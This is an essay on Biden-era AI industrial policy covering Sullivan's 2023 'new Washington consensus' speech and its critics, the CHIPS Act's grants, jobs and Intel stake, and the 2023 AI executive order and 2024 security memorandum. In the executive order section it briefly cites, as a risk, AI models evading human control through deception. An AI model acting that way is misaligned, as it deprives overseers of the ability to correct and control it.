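# The Biden administration's industrial policy for AI and the "new Washington consensus"

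## Jake Sullivan's April 2023 case for industrial policy, and the replies

Industrial policy is government action that steers investment toward chosen sectors of the economy. Between 2022 and January 2025, President Joe Biden's administration used it to shape how the United States makes advanced chips and develops artificial intelligence. Four instruments mattered most for AI: the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories; Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on safe and secure AI; National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, also on AI; and Executive Order 14141 of January 2025, on AI data centers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the reasoning behind the wider policy in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, on April 27, 2023. By then some people were calling the policy a "new Washington consensus," a label Sullivan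 repeated but credited to others.

The original Washington consensus dates from 1989, when the economist John Williamson gave that name to a list of ten policy recommendations for countries willing to reform their economies. In an essay on the International Monetary Fund's website, Moisés Naím recalled that the term became surprisingly popular and gave the world a false impression of clear agreement on how poor countries get richer. The term later became shorthand for free trade, deregulation and privatization, and Sullivan objected to that usage more than to Williamson's list.

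Economists define industrial policy a little more broadly than the everyday sense of factory subsidies. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) counts any policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity for a public goal, which requires the government to promote some activities over others. This includes subsidies, import protection, exemptions from regulation, and public provision of land or training. The paper gives three reasons why markets might need such intervention. First, a company that buys its chips from the cheapest foreign supplier does not bear the risk to national security of depending on that supplier. Second, two products may each be profitable only if somebody else makes the other, so nobody makes either. Third, some public goods help only particular industries, so deciding whether to build a port near a copper mine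 or near a steelworks is industrial policy.

### What a new president can undo alone

The CHIPS and Science Act is a statute with appropriated money. *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes the Congressional Research Service's point that a president cannot repeal a statute alone. The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, treats an appropriation as a law like any other and holds that the president has no unilateral authority to withhold the funds. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that the 1974 law allows temporary withholding in certain circumstances but requires the president to notify Congress.

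An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials of the executive branch. It can affect private companies by changing how those officials carry out existing law. It stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, but a successor can generally revoke it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains. A national security memorandum is a type of presidential directive. Many of these directives are classified, and their names change from one administration to the next, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concludes that both kinds of document have the same substantive effect and remain in force until a president takes further action.

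Biden's successor could revoke EO 14110, NSM-25 and EO 14141 without Congress, but would need Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act. A president can still influence how agencies apply a statute. The Congressional Research Service cites Donald Trump's first executive order, which acknowledged that the executive branch could not decline to enforce the Affordable Care Act but still changed how agencies interpreted and applied it.

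### The argument of the speech

Sullivan opened by thanking the audience for indulging a national security adviser who wanted to discuss economics. In the text the White House published, he described four problems Biden had inherited and linked each to an assumption he thought had failed.

Sullivan said that America's industrial base had hollowed out because policymakers assumed that markets always allocate capital well, whatever competitors do, and that all growth is good growth. Finance prospered while semiconductors and infrastructure atrophied. Policymakers had also expected economic integration to make countries more open and the world more peaceful, but China kept subsidizing steel, clean energy and biotechnology at a massive scale and expanding its military ambitions, Russia invaded its neighbors, and dependence on foreign suppliers became a weakness that rivals could exploit. He said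 too many people believed that the country had to choose between growth and its climate goals. People had also assumed that the gains from trade would spread through society, but many working people did not benefit, and Sullivan thought that democracy had suffered for it.

Of the four arguments, the one about inequality is the least connected to industrial policy. Sullivan named regressive tax cuts, cuts to public investment, corporate concentration and anti-union measures among the main causes of inequality. As critics noted, factory subsidies do not directly address most of these.

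Sullivan proposed five steps. The United States would invest at home. It would work with partners to get them to invest too, because the aim was resilient supply chains rather than self-sufficiency. It would replace traditional trade deals with new kinds of agreement, such as the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a negotiation with thirteen countries on supply chains, clean energy, tax and corruption. It would help raise trillions of dollars for emerging economies, largely by getting the World Bank and the regional development banks to lend more. And it would protect a few key technologies from rivals.

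For the first step, Sullivan said a sector deserves public money if it is foundational to economic growth, strategic for national security, and private industry alone will not invest enough in it to meet the country's ambitions. He said the money should attract private investment, not replace it. He denied that this meant picking winners, and cited as precedents the Pentagon research agency DARPA's work on the internet and NASA's work on commercial satellites.

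The last condition is the main limit on which industries qualify. Many industries are foundational and strategic, and a government that looked only at those two conditions could justify subsidizing nearly anything. Sullivan's main example, semiconductors, clearly meets both. The United States made only about 10 percent of the world's chips, and production of the most advanced ones was concentrated elsewhere. As evidence that public money was having an effect, he cited a *Financial Times* report that large investments in chips and clean energy had risen twentyfold since 2019. That figure suggests that subsidies increase investment, but it doesn't show that the last condition was met. Juhász and colleagues explain that a policy can be effective but inefficient, as when a government boosts investment in steel although the market failure is in pharmaceuticals.

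Sullivan mentioned AI only twice in the speech, once alongside quantum computing and synthetic biology as a technology that depends on chips, and once in a list of forces changing the world. He never applied the test to it. In a second Brookings speech eighteen months later, he said that the administration was finalizing actions to ensure that the infrastructure for training the next generation of AI models "is built right here in the United States." This argument about location fits the security condition, but Sullivan offered no evidence that private companies were unwilling to pay for the infrastructure.

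### Small yard, high fence

The protective step had the most immediate effect on AI. Sullivan called it "small yard, high fence," meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies and ordinary trade in everything else. His chief example was a set of export rules that the Commerce Department had issued on October 7, 2022. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), which gave their purpose as restricting China's ability both to buy and to make certain high-end chips with military uses. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that the rules cover advanced chips, computers that contain them, and some of the equipment for manufacturing them. The law firm adds that the department named AI among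 the applications that such chips and supercomputers enhance. Taking questions after the April speech, Sullivan said that the rules drew their lines "down to the tool" (transcript republished by IRI, an Argentine institute of international relations, 2023). He also expected consultation with allies to restrain any expansion of the controls.

### Cost, jobs and picking winners

Brookings asked ten observers for their reactions to the speech. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, praised it for supplying the international half of a policy that had so far been domestic. Most of the others had reservations, and Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, was the bluntest about cost. He said cheap imports do much to determine American living standards and the competitiveness of American producers. About 60,000 people work in the steel industry and 6 million in industries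 that use steel, so he argued that a policy that raises the price of steel hurts far more workers than it helps. He also distrusted the appeal to resilience. The Jones Act, a 1920s law that reserves domestic shipping for US carriers, was a resilience policy in its day, and by his account it has raised the price of heating oil in New England and hampered hurricane relief in Puerto Rico.

Sullivan replied in October 2024, when he returned to Brookings less than two weeks before the presidential election. David Wessel, the moderator, raised the objection that Americans would pay more for solar energy and other goods. According to the Brookings transcript, Sullivan accepted that every policy involves trade-offs and agreed that broad tariffs harm consumers. He said the administration's own tariffs were confined to strategic sectors where the benefits go beyond the industry concerned. Wessel then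 asked why Biden had kept all of Trump's tariffs, including those on clothing and toys from China. Sullivan cited the approaching election and returned to the newer, targeted tariffs without explaining those on clothing and toys, which fit his account worst. He also gave no figure for what consumers were paying.

The objection about jobs is more technical and, I would say of any policy with two aims, harder to escape.

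David Dollar, a Brookings economist, wrote in the Brookings collection that the administration was using one instrument, industrial policy, to pursue both national security and manufacturing employment, and that each aim undermined the other. "Buy American" rules meant to create jobs upset allies whose help is needed for security, and they slow the adoption of electric vehicles by making them more expensive. New factories would not necessarily add jobs either, since some or all of their workers would come from other employers. Caroline Atkinson had made a similar point from the audience in April 2023, saying that the country was short of workers, not jobs, and that extending the child tax credit would probably do more about inequality. Sullivan answered, according to the IRI transcript, that he was thinking about the next fifty years, that the quality of jobs matters as well as their number,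 and that he supported the social policies too. His answer does not address Dollar's point that new factories may not increase total employment.

The oldest complaint about industrial policy is that governments cannot pick winners. Juhász and colleagues break it into two practical objections: officials do not know enough about where markets fail, and companies will lobby for money whether or not they deserve it. They reply that governments can succeed without consistently picking winners, as long as they stop supporting the losers. A government that never backed a failure would be taking too few risks. US Energy Department loan programs, for example, supported both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar company that failed.

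When Harlan Ullman of the Atlantic Council asked in 2023 how the government would prevent waste, Sullivan said that each of the big spending laws had one senior official responsible for it, and that nothing goes entirely right in markets or in public investment. In a 2024 speech he asked Congress to accept that some startups will not survive and to keep going when an investment falls short. He did not say how officials would identify a failing investment or who would end its funding, and he did not mention lobbying. Antoine van Agtmael, a Brookings trustee, asked why taxpayers take no share of the profits when public investment succeeds, as venture capitalists do. According to the Brookings transcript, Sullivan called the question fair and said he was not entirely opposed to the idea, though government tends to measure its return by the effects on communities and the country.

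Wessel also raised the IMF's warning that trade barriers and industrial policies were fragmenting the world economy and could lower growth. Sullivan acknowledged the risk but quoted his high school soccer coach, "plan beats no plan," to argue that anyone who rejected his answer should offer an alternative. Several critics already had. Dollar wanted childcare, retraining and easier union organizing, and the critics of Sullivan's trade policy had their own program.

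### Trade and allies

Edward Gresser (2023) of the center-left Progressive Policy Institute, writing as a friend of the administration, argued in *The National Security Advisor’s Disquieting Global-Economy Speech* that Sullivan had the history wrong. Sullivan had called tariff reduction the main international economic project of the 1990s. Gresser responded by listing the creation of the World Trade Organization, the entry of formerly communist countries into the world economy, early rules for digital trade, and the first labor and environmental provisions in trade agreements. He also corrected Sullivan's figure for the average US tariff from 2.4 to 2.8 percent.

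Gresser drew on this history to ask why, if American tariffs are low and unimportant, the United States should not trade them away for the labor and environmental commitments Sullivan wanted from other countries. Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, had said in Washington that January that market access is the core of any economic order in the region, and had urged the United States to return to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact it had started and then abandoned. Mireya Solís, writing for Brookings, agreed that the Indo-Pacific framework lacked the essential bargain of a trade agreement, in which countries accept enforceable rules in return for market access. She added that partners expected deals made by the executive branch alone to be short-lived.

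In 2024 Sullivan insisted that the United States was not walking away from trade. According to the White House text, he cited trade volumes above their 2019 level and three completed agreements under the Indo-Pacific framework, and proposed deals for single sectors such as critical minerals. He still offered no general market access and did not mention the Trans-Pacific Partnership, so Kishida's request was no closer to being met than in 2023. Sullivan also again did not address Gresser's criticism that he argued against the policies of the 1990s while ignoring Trump's record from 2017 to 2020.

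Sullivan had a better answer on subsidies. Allies had feared that American incentives would draw factories away to the United States. He replied that the world needed far more clean-energy investment than anyone was making, and that Japan, India, Canada and the European Union had since adopted similar policies. But those policies could also be evidence of a subsidy race. Export controls burden allies in a different way, and van Agtmael had named ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, as a company they would hurt. Sullivan called this burden-sharing and admitted that it is harder to measure than military spending within NATO.

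### China and the size of the yard

In *Implications of the New Washington Consensus* (2023), Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute in Beijing, read the speech as setting out a zero-sum doctrine that uses economic measures to contain China. In Li's view, Washington had given up on changing China through trade and was preparing for a contest between two systems of government, with more state intervention of its own.

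Sullivan rejected the charge in both speeches, denying any "technology blockade" in 2023, when he noted that U.S.-China trade had just set a record, and calling the strategy fundamentally positive-sum in 2024. He also listed four questions that officials ask before imposing a control: whether a technology is foundational to national security, where the United States leads or lags, whether competitors can find substitutes, and how broad a coalition would support the measure. These questions are sensible, but they do not set a limit on controls, because a general-purpose technology such as AI could pass all four and still have mostly civilian uses.

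American critics said much the same about the yard. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out in the Brookings collection that the 2022 rules affected chips for data centers, autonomous vehicles and many AI applications. He also warned that the controls could cost American chip companies so much revenue that they would lack the money to stay ahead, leaving Washington with less to control. Josh Gotbaum, a former Pentagon official, concluded that the yard was hardly small. Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, by contrast wanted full decoupling, because he thought a free-enterprise economy could not safely compete with a state-directed one. Sullivan replied to Cass that a return to Cold War levels of trade would be a mistake.

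In September 2022 Sullivan said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. When Wessel asked whether that was a security argument, Sullivan replied that the speech had been mostly about investment and that controls followed the small-yard principle. Yet the Commerce Department had presented the October rules as reflecting Sullivan's remark, according to a summary of a public briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). This supports the critics because it shows that officials connected the controls with a general technological lead, which is a wider goal than denying China particular weapons. It does not prove Li's claim that containment was the ultimate aim.

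### The view from the left

Critics on the left complained that the new consensus offered poorer countries too little. Phenomenal World's *A New Foreign Policy* (2023) observes that the United States can subsidize heavily because it issues the world's main reserve currency and has a huge domestic market. Developing countries have neither advantage. Many carry heavy debts and rely on costly foreign capital, so an invitation to copy American industrial policy is of limited use to them. The essay also finds nothing on transferring technology, and says the infrastructure partnership Sullivan promoted is short of resources.

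Sullivan largely conceded this problem. In an October 2024 speech, he called for an effort on the scale of the Marshall Plan, the American program that helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War. The administration had asked Congress for $750 million to raise the World Bank's lending capacity by more than $36 billion, but Congress had not yet approved it. At the end of the speech he asked, among other things, whether the United States would commit enough money abroad, and he left that question open.

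## The CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 to 2026

Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022, eight months before Sullivan defended chip subsidies at Brookings. The most important chips for AI are leading-edge logic chips, the most advanced processors. Manufacturers mass-produce them with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light to print very fine circuits. Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Smaller transistors let a chip do more of it per second and per watt, so a developer with older chips needs more chips, electricity and time.

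Most of these chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose main fabs, or chip factories, are in Taiwan, which China claims. A war or blockade could cut off American AI developers' supply. Congress had other worries too. The US share of world chipmaking had fallen from around 37 percent in 1990 to the 10 percent that Sullivan later cited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The pandemic had disrupted chip imports, and some members wanted a domestic source of chips for weapons.

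### What the law pays for

The act gave the Commerce Department $50 billion: $39 billion in incentives for companies that build or expand fabs in the United States, and $11 billion for research. Up to $6 billion of the incentives can go toward lending. Because the government expects borrowers to repay most of what they owe, that sum can support as much as $75 billion in loans and guarantees (GAO, *Semiconductors*, 2026). The act also created an investment tax credit worth 25 percent of what a company spent on a qualifying fab or chipmaking-equipment plant, and Congress raised the rate to 35 percent in 2025. Companies do not compete for the credit as they do for grants, and it has no overall cap.

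A company that takes a grant must agree not to materially expand its chipmaking in China for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. If it breaks the agreement, Commerce can demand the money back.

Congress appropriated the $50 billion, making it available to spend, but only authorized the larger budgets in the "science" half of the law for agencies such as the National Science Foundation. An authorization permits Congress to provide money later but provides none itself. In October 2024, when he presented NSM-25 at the National Defense University, Sullivan complained that Congress "still hasn't appropriated the science part" while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year. He warned that this could leave critical gaps in AI research. The agencies still had their ordinary budgets but lacked the promised growth.

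Critics sometimes overlook the difference between authorized and funded spending when they add up the act's cost. Pollard and Brown (2026), in *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, say that Congress had taxpayers front $280 billion. The total is that high only because it includes science budgets that Congress had authorized but not funded.

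### The public share of TSMC Arizona

TSMC won the largest award, for its campus in Phoenix. Under Biden, the company planned to spend $65 billion on three fabs there, and Commerce offered it up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans. The grant was $6.6 billion, according to a March 2025 news story republished by TechYes, so the remaining $5 billion or so would be loans.

The grant comes to about 10 percent of the $65 billion. If all the spending qualified for the 25 percent tax credit, the credit would add $16.3 billion, bringing the federal share of the cost to about 35 percent. The credit rises to 35 percent for facilities that enter service from 2026 onward, which could add another $6.5 billion, almost as much as the grant, and bring the federal share to 45 percent. These are upper limits, since not every expense qualifies and TSMC's first fab opened too early for the higher rate, but the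 credit is probably still worth much more than the grant.

TSMC has since added $100 billion to its plan twice, in March 2025 and July 2026. According to the July announcement from NIST, the Commerce agency that runs the program, the plan now totals $265 billion for twelve fabrication and packaging facilities. Commerce attributed the increase to a trade deal with Taiwan, while TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, cited demand from American customers. The original grant would cover 2.5 percent of the new total. The tax credit can grow with the plan, but only for fabs whose construction begins before December 31, 2026.

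On December 4, 2026, less than four weeks before that deadline, Trump and Wei attended the groundbreaking for the campus's fifth phase, which the White House celebrated in *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump said the total had reached $365 billion. Within hours, a TSMC spokesperson said that Wei had already mentioned the $100 billion in July and that the official figure remained $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). A White House official stood by the higher figure, but TSMC's matches the Commerce Department's own July release.

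### Awards, payments and delays

Commerce began taking applications in February 2023. It signed preliminary terms with promising applicants, examined their plans and then negotiated final awards. It pays most of the money as a company reaches milestones, such as finishing a building or producing a minimum number of chips. The first final award, to Polar Semiconductor, came in September 2024, 25 months after Biden signed the law. Commerce announced 18 more between the November election and Trump's inauguration.

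By the end of January 2025, 19 companies had awards totaling up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects, and two of them also had loans worth $5.5 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that about 59 percent of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips and 20 percent for leading-edge memory. Intel's award was $7.9 billion, Micron's $6.2 billion and Samsung's $4.7 billion.

By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, or 42 percent of the $31.2 billion in direct funding it had awarded by then. The percentage was that high because $7.9 billion of the payments went to Intel under special terms that Trump's officials negotiated. The other companies together had received about $5.2 billion, or 22 percent of their awards. They had completed 24 milestones, about half by the expected date and all by the contractual deadline. Another nine milestones had passed their expected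 dates but not their deadlines, according to GAO.

TSMC's first Phoenix fab has been making advanced 4-nanometer chips since January 2025. Several other projects are late. The table lists schedule changes that the Congressional Research Service describes, with the explanations companies, local officials or the press gave for them.

| Project | First planned start | Revised start | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
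| TSMC, first Phoenix fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install equipment |
| TSMC, second Phoenix fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertainty over the award; AI demand later sped it up |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding, according to trade press |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Labor and supply shortages, according to the county |
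| Amkor packaging plant, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Change of site and a larger project |

### Jobs

Supporters of the act had also promised jobs. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026) estimated how many it created by comparing changes in employment across counties. They found that the 149 counties that already had semiconductor facilities gained about 110 semiconductor jobs each, a rise of 12.7 percent, relative to 752 counties with other high-tech employers. Fabs were the main target of the funding, and the 83 semiconductor counties that had them gained about 180 jobs each relative to the 66 that did not.

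Nationally, the authors estimate 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the core semiconductor sector and another 15,000 to 30,000 in related work. Dividing the $39 billion in incentives by the highest total, 46,000 jobs, gives roughly $850,000 per job, before counting the tax credit. The calculation is crude, because fabs need expensive machines more than workers and Congress was also paying for security of supply, but it suggests that employment is a weak argument for the program.

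The job gains began in mid-2021, when the Senate took up an earlier version of the bill, and leveled off around the time Biden signed the act. The authors infer that companies hired because they expected subsidies. NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) adds that chip companies' shares rose more than usual on the day senators introduced the earlier bill and barely moved when the act passed.

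The worldwide chip shortages of 2021 are another possible explanation for the gains, because they gave chipmakers a reason to hire regardless of the legislation. The method assumes that the groups of counties would have followed parallel trends without the legislation, and the shortages may have made that assumption false. Comparing chip counties with one another reduces this problem but does not remove it. It is also unclear whether the gains lasted, since national semiconductor employment peaked at more than 205,000 in early 2023 and had fallen to about 190,000 by early 2025.

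### Did the conditions slow construction?

Critics said that Biden's officials had burdened the program with labor, childcare and environmental conditions. Defenders can reply that Congress wrote some of these into the law, which requires applicants to commit to investing in workers and communities, and that training helps address a real shortage of skilled workers. That shortage delayed TSMC's first fab in Arizona, and a plan to bring in specialists from Taiwan then led to a dispute with the state's construction unions. The company and the unions settled the dispute in December 2023 with an agreement that reportedly supported local training and allowed some foreign specialists.

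There is little evidence that the childcare rules delayed projects. The Congressional Research Service attributes delays to uncertain funding, scarce labor, weak customer demand and environmental planning, and does not mention childcare. Commerce has since dropped childcare requirements from some companies' agreements, but GAO does not credit the change with speeding up any project.

Environmental review is more likely to have caused delay. Micron reportedly postponed its fab in Clay after federal officials responded to its plans for limiting environmental damage. Congress had exempted many subsidized projects from the main environmental review law in 2024, but Micron still needed a permit to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. An unsubsidized builder on that site would have needed one too, so any resulting delay was due more to American permitting law than to the CHIPS Act.

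If the act's own conditions did harm, they most likely did so before construction, during the two years it took to make the first award. The Congressional Research Service says that fewer criteria might make reviews faster, with some loss of accountability. It does not estimate how much time the criteria added.

### Would companies have built the fabs anyway?

This question concerns Sullivan's condition that private industry alone would not invest enough. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, and Samsung announced its Taylor fab that November, both before the law passed.

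Defenders answer that the companies were counting on the subsidies. Local press reported that GlobalFoundries was waiting for the act to pass before submitting construction plans, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its award when it delayed its second Phoenix fab. *CHIPS Act Generated Jobs in Affected Counties* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, credits the money with enabling several fabs from Arizona to New York. These examples are better evidence that subsidies affected when companies built than whether they built at all. TSMC later expanded by $200 billion in all without a larger grant, which suggests that other incentives mattered more by then. But demand for AI chips and the threat of tariffs changed at about the same time as the tax credit was increased, so their effects are hard to separate.

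To avoid overpaying, Commerce estimated each project's profits and counted the expected tax credit when it set the size of a grant. For 27 of the first 40 projects, it also negotiated "upside-sharing" agreements, under which a company gives the government part of any profits above a set threshold. According to GAO, these agreements were meant to encourage honest forecasts, because a company that understated its profits to win a larger grant might have to pay some of the money back.

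GAO lists whether a project needs the incentive to be viable in the United States as a separate selection criterion for suppliers of materials and equipment, but not for the fabs that received most of the money.

### Too little leading-edge capacity

For AI, the most serious complaint is that the United States still has few leading-edge fabs. TSMC's second Phoenix fab should start mass production in 2027. Intel said in August 2025 that its newest Arizona fab would reach high-volume production later that year. But it has delayed its Ohio fab until 2030 and warned that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. A subsidy can lower the cost of building a fab without creating demand for its chips. Biden's January 2025 order on data centers tried to add some demand by favoring American-made chips on federal sites.

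The program's defenders can point out that Commerce put most of the money into leading-edge production and that fabs take years to build, with the last project due to be finished in 2033. Other critics think the program favored advanced chips too much. The Congressional Research Service notes that only about 10 percent of the awards went to current-generation and older chips, and that large manufacturers are now cutting production of the older ones.

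Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, questions whether the number of fabs is the right measure. AI systems also need fast memory, optical links and advanced packaging, which combines several chips in one unit. Cytera argues that the United States should build strength at these bottlenecks and rely on allies for much of the rest. That is a reasonable goal for subsidies, but it would leave American developers dependent on Taiwan for many of their processors, the danger that originally worried Congress.

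### Trump's renegotiations

In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked it to "get rid" of the law, according to Axios' *GOP CHIPS champion presses Trump for clarity* (2025). He preferred to use tariffs to bring chipmakers to the United States. Congress instead kept the law and increased the tax credit.

Commerce then sought better terms from companies. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told senators that grants of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate. TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million in the process. Samsung's grant remained at 12.8 percent. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no fab award that Commerce had publicly reduced or withdrawn. Lutnick's measure leaves out the tax credit, so a smaller grant share does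 not necessarily mean a better deal for taxpayers.

The research programs changed much more. Commerce canceled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had appropriated. Most of this was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor research center. Commerce now said the government had created Natcast illegally. The department also ended a $285 million institute for digital twins, which are virtual models of production lines. House Science Committee Democrats (2025) objected that the competition for the institute had followed the letter and intent of the law. GAO found that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning and $64.1 million by changing course on the research center, and that it had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to write one.

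### The Intel stake and later equity deals

In August 2025 the government agreed to take 9.9 percent of Intel in return for money that the company had expected to receive as grants and contract payments. News reports valued the deal at either $8.9 billion or about $11 billion. Intel said that the $8.9 billion for the shares would come from $5.7 billion in CHIPS grants it had not yet received and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make secure chips for the military. The higher figure includes the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received, which brings the total federal investment to $11.1 billion.

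The government got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. It has no seat on the board and, with limited exceptions, must vote as the board recommends. It can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. In exchange for the shares, Commerce removed the remaining milestones from Intel's fab award and counted all six projects as complete, because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. Intel no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

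The deal has been an extremely good investment so far. By mid-July 2026 the shares were worth $44.6 billion, more than all the direct funding that Commerce had awarded to chip companies and their suppliers. This partly addresses van Agtmael's question to Sullivan about why taxpayers get no share of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders supported the plan because it would give taxpayers a share, according to Al Jazeera. But the new agreement is weaker than the old one at getting fabs built, because the government gave up its power to withhold money when Intel misses a milestone. Pollard and Brown worry that Intel could spend the money on lawsuits or other things unrelated to manufacturing.

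Todd Young, a Republican senator from Indiana who helped write the law, objected within days that it was not intended for this purpose, according to the Denver Gazette's *Todd Young says Trump’s federal Intel stake violates the CHIPS Act* (2025). He also said he knew of nobody who had voted for the law and thought it allowed such a stake, according to QOSHE's *GOP author of CHIPS Act says law did not intend government stake*, a copy of a story from The Hill. The law's text gives him some support, since it authorizes direct funding, loans and loan guarantees for fabs but does not list share purchases. That omission does not prove the deal illegal, though Intel warned investors that the courts, Congress or the administration could void it.

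Commerce has since made equity a regular part of its awards. It took shares in USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, for $277 million, and in three companies that received $900 million for research. On July 29, 2026, it signed letters of intent with seven more companies for $874 million. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the government would receive a non-controlling minority stake in each. GlobalFoundries would get up to $300 million for optical links between AI processors, Kepler up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for packaging technology. None of these awards is final until Commerce finishes its review.

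Cytera praises the July letters for avoiding "permanent state ownership," but they avoid it only if the government eventually sells its shares. Young's objection predates the letters and concerned Intel. It may apply less strongly to the letters, because the research part of the law calls for an investment fund to support start-ups. But the law requires Commerce to set up that fund in partnership with the private sector, and GAO reported that as of May 2026 the department had no timeline for involving private investors.

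## The 2023 executive order on AI and the 2024 national security memorandum

Biden signed EO 14110 on October 30, 2023, and NSM-25 on October 24, 2024. Neither came with new money like that Congress had provided in the CHIPS Act, so agencies had to carry them out with their existing powers and budgets. Both documents mix industrial policy with safety policy. In the order, the safety rules for the most advanced models are in section 4 and most of the help for industry is in section 5. Section 3 of NSM-25 covers both safety and help for industry, and section 4 covers the government's own use of AI.

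### Reports on large models and computing clusters

The strictest part of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report information about their work. These are large, general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, or demand information from it, for national defense.

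Companies had to report their training plans, their defenses against theft, and who held each model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Until the Commerce Department set its own definitions, the reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were connected by network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

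At full speed, a computing cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second could train a model at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the training would take 29 days. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which the same cluster could reach in 17 minutes at full speed.

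The reporting section required companies to give Commerce information, but they did not need a license and Commerce could not block a release. The cluster reports would also have been useful for industrial policy, because they would have shown the government how much AI computing capacity the country had and where it was. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to make the reporting duty a regulation in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Companies would report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

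### Visas, computing power and small chip firms

Section 5 of the order was more conventional industrial policy. Biden wanted foreign AI experts to come to the United States "not just to study, but to stay." He told the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to speed up visa processing and clarify the immigration routes for researchers and startup founders. In many of these clauses, he only asked officials to consider new rules, and an executive order cannot raise the visa limits that Congress sets.

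The order also gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data, models and training for researchers. Of the measures in the two documents, this one best meets Sullivan's condition that private industry alone will not invest enough. Companies have little reason to buy computing power for academics who may publish results that competitors can use. NSM-25 later directed the foundation to keep using the pilot to help universities, nonprofits and independent researchers who would otherwise lack these resources.

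Biden told the Commerce Department to use the CHIPS Act's research programs to help chip startups get equipment, data and design technology, and to structure membership in the planned National Semiconductor Technology Center so that small firms could afford to join. When Commerce later canceled Natcast's award for the center, it removed the main means of providing this help.

### NSM-25 and the American lead

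The executive order called for a memorandum on AI and national security. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting document as almost 40 pages long and mainly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

Biden (2024) begins Section 3 of the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* with an economic argument that Sullivan's 2023 speech lacked. He writes that rivals might soon spend sums on research that American developers "cannot match without appropriately supportive Government policies." This differs from Sullivan's condition about private investment, because American companies could invest heavily and still fall behind a rival with a larger state budget. The memorandum gives no figures for either side's spending, so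 a reader cannot tell how likely that was.

Biden then set out several ways to protect the lead:

- He made it a national security priority to help noncitizens with advanced AI skills enter and work in the country, and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal power to attract them.
- He asked his chief economic adviser to assess the American AI industry's advantage and the risks to it. The assessment could cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity.
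- He put the White House chief of staff's office in charge of efforts to speed up permits for data centers, power plants, transmission lines and fiber cables.
- He told five parts of the government, including the Energy and Commerce departments, to use their existing powers to invest in strategic AI technologies and to work out whether they needed new ones.

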